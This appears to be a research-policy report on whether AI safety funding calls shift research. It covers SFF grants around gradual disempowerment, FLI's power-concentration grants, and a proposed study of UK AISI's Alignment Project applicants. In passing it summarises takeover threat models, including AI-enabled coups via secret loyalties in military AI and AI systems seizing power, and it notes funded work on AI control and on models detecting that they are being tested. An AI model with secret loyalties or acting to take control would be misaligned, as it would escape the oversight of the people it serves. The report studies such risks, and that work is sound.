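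| Definition | Projects | Share of the programme | Maximum funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1 | 5% | £0.2 million |
| Test above | 3 | 15% | £0.6 million |
| Broad | 10 | 50% | £2 million |
| Everything the institute calls systemic | 20 | 100% | £4 million |

An analyst who used the narrow definition before a programme and the broad one after it would find tenfold growth even if nothing had changed. If each project led to two papers, the programme would produce 2 papers on the subject under the narrow definition, 20 under the broad one and 40 under the institute's own. Those are 0.05%, 0.5% and 1% of the 3,813 safety papers that the history dataset counted for 2025. The gap between these definitions is about as large as the effect that the designers of a good programme might hope for.

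Counting papers that use the term "systemic AI safety" would exaggerate growth, although it would avoid these judgements. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* calls it "an emerging area of research", so a count by name starts near zero. But the institute told applicants that the subject draws on safety engineering and on research into how technology affects society, both of which are well established. The institute planned to tell applicants by mid-December 2024 whether they had made the shortlist, which left them little time to develop something new, so many probably adapted work they already had in mind.

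### Research that never mentions AI safety

A count of AI safety papers would also miss most of the relevant economics, law and political science. "Gradual Disempowerment" by Kulveit and colleagues, one of the best-known structural arguments, relies on such work. It cites a 1987 book on rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens, and a 2018 economics paper on technology that replaces workers. It also proposes measuring AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. An economist who measured these would probably publish in an economics journal and have no reason to use the words "AI safety".

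Conversely, papers funded by donors to AI safety may never appear in a count of safety research. For example, the grant table of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) includes $400,000 in 2024 for Erik Brynjolfsson's work at Stanford, under the heading "Economics of Transformative AI".

Counting only the safety literature can make relabelling across disciplines look like growth. Suppose researchers publish 550 papers a year on structural risk, 50 as AI safety and 500 in other disciplines. If a grant programme then persuades economists to present 50 of the 500 as AI safety, the safety count doubles to 100, but the total is still 550.

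Counting the outside papers makes a share harder to calculate, because the total has to expand too. If an analyst adds 500 papers from economics and law to the work on structural risk, the total for the field should also include all the other research in those disciplines that bears on AI risk, and nobody has defined which research that is. It may be better not to calculate a share for this subject. An analyst could instead write down 20 specific questions, such as how governments behave when they no longer depend on taxing wages, and ask specialists in each discipline to find the papers that addressed them in 2022 and in 2026. That would show whether the amount of work had grown, regardless of how the papers were labelled.

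### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on them. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. Firms need workers, workers spend what they earn, and governments depend on the taxes and cooperation of both. If AI does most of the work, each of these dependencies weakens. Redistributing AI profits would replace people's income but not their leverage over the state. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of replacing more people. All of this could happen without any AI system malfunctioning or seizing power, so it is a structural risk even under the narrow definition.

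The paper appeared in January 2025, but Kulveit and colleagues trace the idea to Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 described a future in which evolutionary pressures slowly erode human values. The table lists some later steps in the idea's development alongside SFF's grants to people who worked on it. ACS stands for Alignment of Complex Systems, Kulveit's group.

| Year | Ideas and meetings | SFF recommendations |
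|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Critch and Krueger urge research on the side effects of many interacting AI systems | |
| 2021 | | $1 million to Krueger's group, $898,000 to Critch |
| 2022 | | $425,000 to ACS |
| 2023 | Critch and Russell describe a gradual handover of control to AI | $58,000 to ACS |
| 2024 | Kasirzadeh describes risks that accumulate until society breaks down | $64,000 to ACS |
| 2025 | *Gradual Disempowerment*; workshops in July and December | $706,000 to ACS |
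| 2026 | Third workshop; papers by other researchers | $1.58 million to ACS |

ACS received recommendations for $547,000 before the paper and about $2.29 million after it. The later total includes $534,000 in matching pledges, which SFF's donor pays only if other people give too, and $622,000 from a second donor, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) was giving more than it had planned, so the increase in ACS's funding may not be due to the paper alone. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* gives the round's total as $34 million, compared with an earlier estimate of $10–20 million. Of the $706,000 for ACS, $689,000 came from a panel of three evaluators called the Freedom Track, which recommended almost $14 million altogether when SFF had expected $2–4 million. The six evaluators on the main panel recommended only $17,000 for ACS.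 The increase therefore depended largely on which panel favored the group and how much that panel could give.

All the grants to ACS are for general support, so the table doesn't show how much of the money paid for work on gradual disempowerment. Searching grant titles for the phrase would be worse, because it would miss ACS, which developed the idea, and count a $100,000 grant for a feature film, the one title containing the phrase in Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. SFF's 2026 list also has $100,000 for "GD Research", but it's unclear whether "GD" stands for gradual disempowerment.

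### Workshops and later papers

The workshops depended heavily on the people who wrote the paper. Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, names four organisers of the first workshop, all of them among the paper's six authors. A fifth author, Deger Turan, spoke at the second, according to *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*. The third took place in Berkeley in May 2026 and invited economists, political scientists and sociologists (*Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*). Three workshops in under a year show that the organisers were persistent, but they are weak evidence of independent interest unless many participants were new to the subject.

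In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Duvenaud, one of the organisers, said the aim was to "begin building a new field of research". That field would be hard to track with a keyword count, because the workshops' title changed after the first meeting. The P-AGI group's *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop* has a similar name but is about how AI will change scientific research.

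Papers by other people are better evidence that the idea has spread. Sahoo, then a fellow of a mentorship programme for alignment researchers, argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026) that governments' habit of attending to visible crises helps push people out of decisions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming uninterrupted technical progress. Both would count as papers on structural risk, though the second attacks the argument. The original also has a conference version, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), so an analyst should avoid counting it twice.

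### Whether the money came first

Funding came both before and after the ideas. Critch and Krueger published in 2020, and SFF supported each of them in 2021. Both later wrote about gradual loss of control with other colleagues, and larger grants to ACS followed. A study would suggest that funders led if it began in 2021, but that they followed if it began in 2025.

Grants from 2025 and 2026 can't have paid for the paper Kulveit and colleagues published in January 2025, although the hope of future grants could have influenced it. Earlier grants could have contributed, but their dates don't show that the paper needed them. Kulveit and colleagues thank several people for feedback and name no funder. Their employers included universities in Prague, Montreal and Toronto and the British research agency ARIA. Lists of AI safety grants rarely include salaries from such places.

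Even if SFF's early money was essential, it wouldn't show that targeted funding worked. ACS received general support and chose its own subject, which in 2023 included interactions between language models. The case would be evidence for giving open grants to researchers with good judgement, which is nearly the opposite of issuing a call for proposals on a set topic.

The group's 2022 application and the evaluators' 2025 notes would be more informative than the dates. If the application proposed to study how people lose influence over economies and states, the grant probably helped produce the paper. If the evaluators cited the paper as their reason for recommending more money, the idea attracted the later funding. The British applications could provide a separate check, because they were due before the paper came out. Any of the 300 proposals that made a similar argument would show that interest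 in it was already growing without the paper's influence.

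## Power concentration and the Future of Life Institute's grants

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, opened a grant call on AI-driven power concentration in summer 2024. It offered up to $4 million and made 13 awards. The subject became much more prominent in 2025, but its best-known work seems to have come from people FLI hadn't funded. The subject is also so small that a single grant can change its apparent share of the field.

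### What FLI asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* defines power broadly, as owning a decisive part of the world's resources, controlling public attention, or firmly controlling political authority. FLI was worried about governments that use AI for surveillance and companies that outgrow elected governments. It also included a future in which AI systems hold all the power, which falls outside 80,000 Hours' definition of power concentration.

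Eligible subjects included AI built under public control, assistants loyal to their users rather than to a company, safe ways to release open models, and income redistribution once labour has lost its value. Applicants could also propose new ways to find out what the public wants, or legal remedies for abuses of power by AI companies. The list was open-ended, but it didn't mention coups or secret loyalties, which became the most discussed aspects of power concentration a year later.

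FLI discouraged projects that "simply double-down on existing anti-concentration mechanisms", which is a reasonable safeguard against groups relabelling their usual antitrust work. But FLI also asked applicants to describe their track records and allowed grants for the general running costs of organisations already working on the problem. The call therefore permitted recipients to continue an existing line of work.

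### How much the awards were worth

The 13 awards total about $5.6 million according to secondary records, well above the announced maximum. Seven of them total $3.16 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's pages on the *OpenMined Foundation*, *CalMatters* (2025), the *Peace Research and Education Program*, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2025), the *Institute for Security and Technology*, the *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative* (2025) and *Formation Research*.

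These seven awards add up to $3.16 million, and the total for all the awards could be either $4 million or $5.6 million. The other six would have to average about $140,000 for the lower total and about $407,000 for the higher one. Both averages are within the $100,000–500,000 that FLI expected to give each project. OpenMined's award of $1.66 million is above that range and makes up more than half of the $3.16 million.

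The amounts are also those FLI recommended, and it may not yet have paid them in full. FLI pays for multi-year projects in annual instalments and asks for an interim report before each new instalment.

### Old work and new work

The table lists nine projects that FLI has summarised and gives the recommended amounts for six. The last column is a judgement based on the summaries and what is known about the recipients' earlier work.

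| Project | Kind of work | Amount | Continuation or new |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined: a system in which data owners keep their data and earn money per query | Software | $1,661,750 | Continuation |
| Center for AI Safety: a call for research on safeguards for open models | Research | | Continuation |
| Mila: simulations to test defences against manipulation | Research | | Probably continuation |
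| CalMatters and The Markup: investigations and data on AI companies' influence | Journalism | $350,000 | Partly new |
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists: articles on how AI developers gain power | Journalism | $315,975 | Unclear |
| Institute for Security and Technology: how antitrust decisions should weigh national security | Policy | $242,981 | Unclear |
| Review of laws and programmes on AI-enabled mass surveillance | Policy | | Unclear |
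| Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative: an index of authoritarian AI risk | Research | $157,565 | Seems new |
| Formation Research: forecasts and a benchmark for lock-in risk | Research | $80,300 | Seems new |

Four of the nine grants fund research, and a count of safety papers would probably miss most of the other five. Journalism can still help researchers. CalMatters, for instance, planned to expand its tools for tracking campaign contributions and lobbying, and to publish datasets on who influences AI development.

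OpenMined is the clearest case of a grant continuing work already under way. The Sloan Foundation gave it two years of core support in 2021. By then, its tools already let researchers study sensitive data without copying or moving it. Open Philanthropy's *OpenMined software for AI audits* records a further $6 million for software that gives outside auditors access to AI systems. Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists $10.9 million more for evaluating advanced models. FLI's award is about a tenth of those two grants combined, so OpenMined would very likely have kept developing this technology without it.

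The project is arguably new work because its purpose was different. The earlier grants helped researchers and auditors examine data or models safely. FLI paid for a prototype that lets news organisations and other data providers keep control of their material and charge AI companies for using it. If that worked, it could shift some bargaining power away from the companies. Most of the underlying software already existed, but OpenMined might never have built this version without FLI's money.

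The Center for AI Safety's project concerns *tamper-resistant safeguards*, protections that people can't easily remove from an open model by training it further. FLI describes the project as building on previous work. The project bears on power concentration because companies have a good argument for keeping their best models closed as long as open ones are dangerous, and better safeguards would weaken that argument. But the usual reason for such safeguards is to prevent misuse, and a researcher could do the same experiments without thinking about power. Because the center planned to use the award for its own call, any redirection would happen among the researchers who answered it, so an analyst should look at their earlier papers.

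The lead investigator at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, studies language models as agents in social simulations, as the publications listed on Mila's page *Maximilian Puelma Touzel* show. Using such simulations to test defences against political manipulation is a small extension of that work. Some of the papers may have resulted from the award, so only those that predate it are evidence that the award continued existing research.

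Formation Research's work on lock-in, the process by which bad arrangements become permanent, looks most like new work. In autumn 2024 its founder wrote in Manifund's *Minimising Lock-In Risk* that there had been almost no empirical work on the subject since the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered it in 2014. An award of $80,300 could decide whether a two-person organisation did the work at all. But the founder had chosen the subject before receiving the award and was looking for money elsewhere. FLI's call was already open by then and may have encouraged the plan, though the dates alone can't show that. Lock-in also includes an AI system taking control for itself, so only part of this work is about powerful people.

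The index of authoritarian AI risk is similarly ambiguous. Political scientists have long scored countries on how democratic they are, and the Cambridge team could borrow their methods. How much AI contributes to the decline of democracy, including in mature democracies, is a newer question. We would learn more from comparing the eight-page proposals with the applicants' earlier papers, as in the relabelling test, than from the titles.

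FLI had also supported related work under other names before the call. FLI's *Collective Intelligence Project* (2023) records $150,000 for assemblies that give the public a say in how AI is governed, which would fit the later call's interest in public preferences. In early 2024, FLI invited designs for global institutions to govern advanced AI. According to FLI's *New $4 million grants program!*, the ideas FLI funded included a "CERN for AI", which resembles the public AI on the later list. In July 2024, FLI co-hosted a workshop on a safety net for people who lose their jobs to AI.

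The Future of Life Institute (FLI) kept funding similar work outside the call. Its *2025 Grants* includes an initiative on the relationship between large technology companies and governments. Counting only grants made under the heading "power concentration" will show a jump from zero to 13, while sorting all of FLI's grants by content would show a smaller increase from a higher starting point.

### A baseline of a few dozen people

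80,000 Hours made its estimate of "a few dozen people" in September 2025, and the estimate covers a handful of organisations. At the time, FLI's programme was the only public grant round on the subject that 80,000 Hours knew of, though more money was available privately.

"A few dozen" could mean 24 people or 60. If each of FLI's 13 awards had brought in one new person, the number of people working on the subject would have grown by 54% from 24 or by 22% from 60, so the number of people added is more informative than the percentage. A growth rate for public funding is impossible to calculate because the known amount before the call was zero.

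One organisation can account for much of the work on power concentration. Forethought, a non-profit that studies how to manage the transition to very advanced AI, planned for about 13 full-time equivalents in 2026, or 16 if it raised enough money to expand (Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025)). Thirteen people would be between a fifth and a half of a field of 24 to 60. But Forethought also works on the character of AI systems, deals with AIs and the governance of space, so only part of its effort goes to power concentration.

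80,000 Hours and FLI also define power concentration differently. 80,000 Hours counted people who work on extreme concentration driven by AI, and noted that many more in government, law and universities work on milder forms. FLI's wider definition includes some of this milder work. A CalMatters reporter who investigates AI lobbying may be doing what FLI wanted without being among the few dozen people 80,000 Hours counted. An analyst therefore can't simply add FLI's recipients to the 80,000 Hours baseline.

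By late 2026 the estimate of how many people worked on power concentration was more than a year old and probably too low. Forethought had expected to hire at least three researchers. Others were trying to start work on the subject, including Manifund's *Detailed threat models for AI-enabled extreme power concentration*, a project that sought money to work out how a small group might gain lasting control. These signs of growth can't be added up to produce a new headcount, because they leave out anyone who stopped working on the subject.

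The 2025 description of FLI's call as the only public round might still hold under a strict definition. However, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Freedom Track was several times larger than FLI's programme in 2026. *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* shows that the track had already run in 2024, so if it counts, FLI's call was not the only round in 2025 either. The fund's 2026 recommendations include $338,000 for the AI & Democracy Foundation (Survival and Flourishing Fund), whose name suggests related work but doesn't show how much of it concerns extreme concentration.

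Power concentration is such a small research subject that an analyst would do better to list the people and projects by name, along with what each person studied before and the share of their time they now spend on it.

Even a complete list of publications would miss some of the work. 80,000 Hours warns that detailed accounts of how to seize power could give ambitious people ideas, so careful researchers may keep some of their findings private. 80,000 Hours also advises most people, for now, to bear the risk in mind rather than work on it directly. A low headcount could partly reflect that advice. A funder might achieve more by persuading people who already audit AI systems to check for secret loyalties than by creating new specialists.

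### Where the ideas of 2025 came from

The work most associated with the rise of research on power concentration is *AI-enabled coups*, published in April 2025 by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They argued that a small group could use AI to seize power, and that this risk was much more neglected than a takeover by AI systems themselves.

A coup normally depends on many people, such as soldiers and officials, who may refuse to take part. AI systems that can do their work would remove that obstacle. 80,000 Hours describes three ways someone could gain control of enough military AI for a coup. The systems might be built to obey a head of state rather than the law, they might have secret loyalties that pass from one generation of AI to the next, or a group with superior hacking tools might break into them.

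Competition between states could rush even cautious armed forces into using such systems before testing them thoroughly, and testing might not reveal a well-hidden loyalty. The force also does not need to be large. In several past coups, a few battalions succeeded because they persuaded the rest of the army to stay out.

This risk may not be separate from misaligned AI. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust AI systems to carry it out, which would also make it easier for those systems to seize power. If so, work on secret loyalties is also ordinary alignment research, and how it is classified will affect each subject's share of the research.

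There is no obvious way that FLI's call could have funded these ideas. None of the nine summarised projects concerns coups, and Davidson works at Forethought, which raises most of its money from private donors. *Forethought has room for more funding* reports that Coefficient Giving and the advisory group Longview Philanthropy both recommend Forethought to donors, but that Good Ventures, Coefficient's main funder, did not consider it a good fit. Forethought asks for fairly unrestricted support and warns donors that its research topics may change. Its planned budget for 2026 was $4.1–5.1 million, about as much as FLI's whole programme.

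Davidson studied how fast AI progress could accelerate and more recently turned to coups, according to AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). No targeted grant seems to have prompted the change. He worked at an organisation that could choose its own questions, and *Gradual Disempowerment* also came from a group with that freedom.

FLI's call could have influenced the report indirectly, since it opened about nine months before the report came out. FLI announced the call to more than 43,000 newsletter subscribers, and the news site Semafor covered it. The call may have made the subject seem more respectable or encouraged people who never applied. FLI also interviewed Davidson on its podcast after the report came out, which helped to publicise the ideas but can't explain why he and his colleagues wrote the report.

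Some of Forethought's funding came in response to its ideas. In February 2026, five people with budgets to distribute through Manifund gave it $365,000. One of them, the safety researcher Ethan Perez, wrote that Forethought's work had raised research areas he and some collaborators hadn't previously considered or prioritised. If that is accurate, Forethought's writing redirected researchers who hadn't received a grant to change subject. A testimonial on Forethought's Manifund fundraising page cites the coups report in particular as a reason to support it. Both statements come from admirers, and Perez was writing about Forethought's work in general. Still, they describe a route from ideas to funding that a study of funding calls would miss.

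Political events may have mattered more than either. Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, and the heads of several large technology companies attended his inauguration. This gave people who had never heard of FLI's call new reasons to think about the ties between governments and AI companies. The coups report appeared three months later, but its authors had presumably begun it before the inauguration, so the inauguration better explains why the report received attention than why it was written.

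These explanations predict growth in different areas. Political events should increase interest in corporate and government power generally, including among people far from AI safety. FLI's call should have its largest effect on the subjects it listed, such as public AI or safe release of open models. Private support for Forethought should increase work on coups, and Forethought's plans for 2026 included helping others study how to detect secret loyalties and passing on its work on military command structures. So far, the best-documented growth is in work on coups, which was not on FLI's list. That counts against the call as the main cause, though the list was open-ended and some of the projects FLI funded are probably unfinished.

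### Learning who works on the problem

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had aims beyond redirecting researchers. It said its initial goal was "to understand who is working on this problem" and how, and to fund promising projects. It described the 13 awards as early efforts in what it hoped would become a strong field.

If a group has studied AI and surveillance law for five years and uses an FLI grant to continue the same work, a measure of redirection would score that grant at zero. But FLI may have first learned of the group through its application, and could now introduce it to other funders or to researchers with similar interests. Rejected applications can also help FLI find groups.

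FLI could judge its success by how many applicants were new to it, how many different approaches they proposed, and whether it later worked with any of them. It could also publish anonymous totals showing what applicants had worked on before and how much of their time they had spent on power concentration. Those figures would cover only people who applied to FLI, but they would give the next funder a more precise baseline than "a few dozen".

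## What following the applicants of a current funding round could show

No programme on the three neglected subjects has published the records needed to compare funded applicants with rejected ones. The Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), would be a good place to try this comparison because it is large, drew on many disciplines, and chose its first winners only recently. It funds research on AI control and on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), though it isn't aimed at any of the three subjects.

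### The first round

UK AISI opened the call on 30 July 2025 with about £15 million and closed it six weeks later. According to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. By the time it announced the awards in February 2026, new partners had raised the money available to £27 million, or about $36 million. That is a lot for this kind of research, given that Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's 2024 spending on technical alignment and oversight projects at around $12 million.

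UK AISI deliberately chose research areas that it thought the AI safety community "currently underrates". *The Alignment Project*, UK AISI's entry for the call in the government's grant directory, also invited people from many fields "who may have never considered this topic before".

The winning projects span mathematics, learning theory (the mathematical study of what a system can learn from data), economics and cognitive science. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak, also economists, won an award to study misalignment and trust between people and AI (TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!*, 2026). CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that helps fund the programme, describes a project by Yonatan Kahn that uses simulated particle-physics data to test how AI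 systems learn. At Stanford, Ben Van Roy is building a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system (Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*).

Nobody seems to have published how many of the applicants or winners were new to alignment. A list of their disciplines is a poor substitute, because an economist may have worked on alignment for years and a computer scientist may never have done so. Some winners clearly aren't new, such as LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, which already worked on making AI safe by design. Others are hard to classify. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli will test whether a training method that Silverstein had already helped to develop can make AI models more predictable, and this may be the method's first use for alignment.

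The selection may also have favoured people already in the field. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) told career changers that they were less likely to be approved without evidence that they had delivered work in the field. Newcomers could therefore make up a much smaller share of the 60 winners than of the 800 applications.

### How to follow the applicants

The study could adapt the design that Mancuso and Broström used in Sweden.

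1. List the lead applicants in three groups: 60 funded, 41 shortlisted but unfunded, and about 700 rejected at the first stage. One person could submit several proposals, so there may be fewer people than applications.
2. Collect everything they published in the five years before the call and in each year after it. Applicants had to list relevant publications, which makes it easier to find the right person in a database.
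3. Score the topic similarity of each paper to the call, and average the scores for each person.
4. Find perhaps ten non-applicants for each applicant, with the same discipline, seniority and output. Mancuso and Broström also matched people on their similarity to the call in each of the previous five years, so that both groups had been approaching the subject at the same pace.
5. Compare how much each group's scores changed.

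Scoring is the hardest step. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides the subject into questions for each discipline. An economist's old papers on incentives may already resemble the economics questions, even if the papers have nothing to do with AI. The institute also says that many of its alignment questions concern debate and related oversight methods, because its own team has concentrated on them. Scoring papers against the whole text would therefore favour those on debate.

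An analyst could instead score each paper against the questions for its own discipline. Readers who don't know the author or the date could then judge whether each paper in a sample addresses either of the call's two challenges: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. The analyst would need the July 2025 version of the text, since the institute planned to revise it.

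Mancuso and Broström smoothed each person's scores over three years. That works for a long study, but in a short one it would mix papers from 2026 into the score for 2025 and blur the change. Taking one average for all the years before the call and another for all the years after it avoids the problem.

### What the equation measures

The basic comparison is

similarity(*i*, *t*) = person effect(*i*) + year effect(*t*) + *b* × funded(*i*) × after(*t*) + error(*i*, *t*),

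where *i* is a researcher and *t* a year. The person effect allows each researcher to have a different usual level of similarity. The year effect covers changes that everyone in the data shares. The product funded × after equals 1 for funded researchers in the years after the award and 0 otherwise, so *b* is the extra change among those who got the money.

The invented scores below are in standard deviations.

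| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.6 |
| Shortlisted but unfunded | 0.1 | 0.6 | +0.5 |
| Matched non-applicants | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.1 |

If the data contain only the funded and unfunded applicants, *b* is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, and the programme seems to have done very little. But both groups moved much further than the non-applicants, and the year effect absorbs the movement they share. Adding the non-applicants and a second term, *a* × applied(*i*) × after(*t*), separates the applicants' extra movement from the year effect. Then *a* is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and *b* is still 0.1.

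The coefficient *a* includes the effect of applying and any earlier interest. It also includes the effect of expert help, because each shortlisted applicant worked with a researcher from the institute for three or four weeks to improve the proposal. The coefficient *b* covers what only the winners received, which can include computing credits and regular conversations with an expert as well as money. The "after" period should begin with the call for proposals when estimating *a* and with the award when estimating *b*.

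Given RoRI's results, the analyst should estimate *b* twice, once with all of a winner's papers and once without those that acknowledge the grant. If the second estimate is close to zero, the winners probably added a project and otherwise carried on as before.

### How large an effect the study could detect

A study with 80% *power* has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the smallest difference it can detect that reliably is about

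(1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂),

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two groups. For 60 funded and 41 unfunded applicants, this is 2.80 × 0.203, or 0.57 standard deviations. Other comparisons within the same round can detect smaller differences.

| Comparison | Smallest difference reliably detected |
|---|---|
| 60 funded and 41 shortlisted but unfunded | 0.57 |
| 60 funded and 700 rejected at the first stage | 0.38 |
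| 101 shortlisted and 1,010 matched non-applicants | 0.29 |
| 800 applicants and 8,000 matched non-applicants | 0.10 |

In Sweden, applicants moved 0.12 standard deviations further towards the call than non-applicants did. Winners moved 0.016 less than rejected applicants, a difference that could easily be chance. If the Alignment Project had similar effects, a study of all 800 applicants could probably detect the movement among applicants, but a study of the shortlist would almost certainly miss the effect of the money. If the shortlist study found no effect, the true effect could still be anywhere from −0.4 to +0.4.

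The 0.57 is in standard deviations of the *change* in people's scores, while the Swedish figures are in standard deviations of the scores themselves. The two units are equal if people's scores before and after the call have a correlation of 0.5. If researchers are more consistent and the correlation is 0.8, changes vary only √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) = 0.63 times as much as scores, and the study could detect a difference as small as 0.36 in the Swedish units. That is still three times the Swedish difference between applicants and non-applicants.

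Comparing winners with the 700 people rejected at the first stage gives more statistical power but a worse comparison, since the rejected proposals were presumably weaker or less relevant. In *The Value of Research Funding for Knowledge Creation and Dissemination*, a study of 20,476 Swiss grant applications, Heyard and Hottenrott (2020) dealt with this problem by pairing winners with unsuccessful applicants whose proposals reviewers had scored similarly.

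The Alignment Project offers another way to find similar applicants. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's £5.6 million did not affect how the institute chose projects and allowed more of the already-vetted ones to be funded. The late contributions from all partners came to £12 million, enough for about 27 projects at the average award of about £450,000. If the institute ranked the proposals, the 27 lowest-ranked winners are probably the most similar to the 41 who missed out. With groups this small, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

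### A ceiling on the direct effect of $10 million

However much a call affects individual researchers, its direct effect on the whole field is limited by the number of papers it can fund. Suppose the $10 million multi-agent call funds 33 grants of $300,000, and each grant produces four papers over two years. That is 132 papers, or 66 a year, which is 1.7% of the 3,813 safety papers counted for 2025.

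This calculation assumes that all the money goes to the smaller kind of grant, that nobody would have written any of the papers without the funding, that all the papers are on the funded subject, and that the field stays the same size. The first three assumptions mostly push the figure up. Four papers per grant is a guess, but it is reasonable because it comes to about 13 papers per $1 million, and Heyard and Hottenrott cite research on American universities that found 10 to 16 additional articles for the same sum. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

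| Assumption changed | Papers a year | Share of the field |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 1.7% |
| 10 to 16 papers per $1 million | 50–80 | 1.3–2.1% |
| Ten grants of $1 million, with four papers each | 20 | 0.5% |
| One extra paper a year from each of 33 grants | 33 | 0.9% |
| One extra paper in five years from each of 33 grants | About 7 | 0.2% |
| The field grows by 74% a year for two more years | 66 | 0.6% |

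The two rows on extra papers come from comparisons between people. Heyard and Hottenrott found that, for three years, Swiss winners published about one more article a year than similar unsuccessful applicants. They also cite a study of American biomedical grants that found only about one additional publication over five years. These estimates are lower partly because they leave out papers that researchers would have written anyway.

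Even 1.7% would be a large increase for a small subject. If multi-agent safety has the same share of these 3,813 papers as in the two conference counts, it has between 34 and 72 papers a year, and another 66 would double or triple it. But 1.7 percentage points is not much more than the difference between its shares in those two counts.

The ceiling also leaves out everyone who changes subject without a grant. Suppose the call has 400 unsuccessful applicants, and one in ten then writes one extra paper on the subject each year. Those 40 papers would add more than 50% to the direct effect.

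### What would get in the way

Confidentiality is the most immediate obstacle, because UK AISI has published only the winners' names. Outsiders can compare winners only with non-applicants, which can't isolate the effect of the money. Asking rejected applicants to come forward wouldn't help much, since those who had continued the work would be the most likely to reply. The Swedish foundation solved the problem by giving researchers its records, and in the Swiss study one of the two authors worked for the funder. UK AISI could take either approach without publishing the rejected applicants' names.

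Some unfunded applicants will find funding elsewhere. UK AISI's *Grants* describes another fund at the institute, which offers up to £200,000 per project, and Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety research on open models. If a grant moves a researcher by 0.4 standard deviations, and 20 of the 41 unfunded applicants get an equivalent grant from someone else, the measured difference between winners and unfunded applicants would fall to about 0.2. Dropping those 20 from the study would be a mistake, because the winners would then be compared only with people whom several funders had turned down.

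UK AISI had expected to reopen applications in summer 2026 but now considers a similar programme unlikely this year. Without a new round, fewer applicants will win later money from the same programme, which keeps the comparison cleaner, but there will be no second round to add to the sample.

Projects last one year by default, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*, so many that began in early 2026 are still running, and some will take longer. The ELLIS Institute (2026), a German research centre, has a two-year award that pays five people to study whether models can tell when they are being tested. A first comparison would make sense in 2028, to allow time for publication. Another in 2031 would show whether the shift fades after four to five years, as it did among the biomedical scientists Myers studied.

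Some work will never appear in public. Companies could apply, and may receive investment in exchange for equity. The institute decides on publication limits case by case, and AI companies may hire researchers from any of the groups. Someone who publishes nothing after joining a company hasn't necessarily left alignment, so the analyst should treat the later score as unknown. If that happens to 10 of the 60 winners, and each could have moved by anything from zero to one standard deviation, the average for all winners is uncertain by 0.17 standard deviations, which is more than the difference between applicants and non-applicants in Sweden.

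AI tools that help people write papers faster can make a researcher appear to move away from alignment while publishing more on it. Suppose a researcher goes from one alignment paper out of four a year to two out of twelve. Their alignment output has doubled, but its share of their papers has fallen from 25% to 17%, and their average topic similarity will probably fall too. The year effect corrects for this only if every group gains equally from the tools. Winners may gain more, because their awards can include credits for commercial models. An analyst should report the number of papers on the subject as well as the average score, and ask people how they divide their time, since faster writing doesn't inflate that measure.

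The ceiling on the $10 million call has the same weakness. If AI tools triple every researcher's output, with or without a grant, the call pays for 198 papers a year, but that is still only 1.7% of the field's papers.

### What funders could record now

UK AISI already collects part of what the study needs. Applicants list their publications and must declare other funding for the project, and winners submit a final evaluation report. But that report covers only people who got the money. For future rounds, a funder could add a few things to the application form and its own files:

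- how much of their time applicants spent on the subject in the past two years, and whether they had published on it before
- what they expect to work on if they don't get the grant, and where else they have applied for the same project
- permission to look up their later papers and send them a short survey each year, whatever the outcome
- reviewers' scores, the final ranking, and which awards depended on late contributions
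- a dated copy of the call, so that nobody scores papers against a later version

An annual ten-minute survey of all 101 shortlisted applicants would take about 17 hours of their combined time each year. It would also test the forecasts on the form. If most unfunded applicants do what they proposed anyway, the funder should be more sceptical when the next group says its projects depend on the grant.

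The institute could use the publications listed by applicants in the round that has already taken place to identify newcomers to the field, then release a table of how many applied, reached the shortlist and won. If newcomers made up 400 of the 800 applicants but only 15 of the 60 winners, the call would have attracted people from outside the field, but most of them would have been rejected. The table could show this well before any papers appear.

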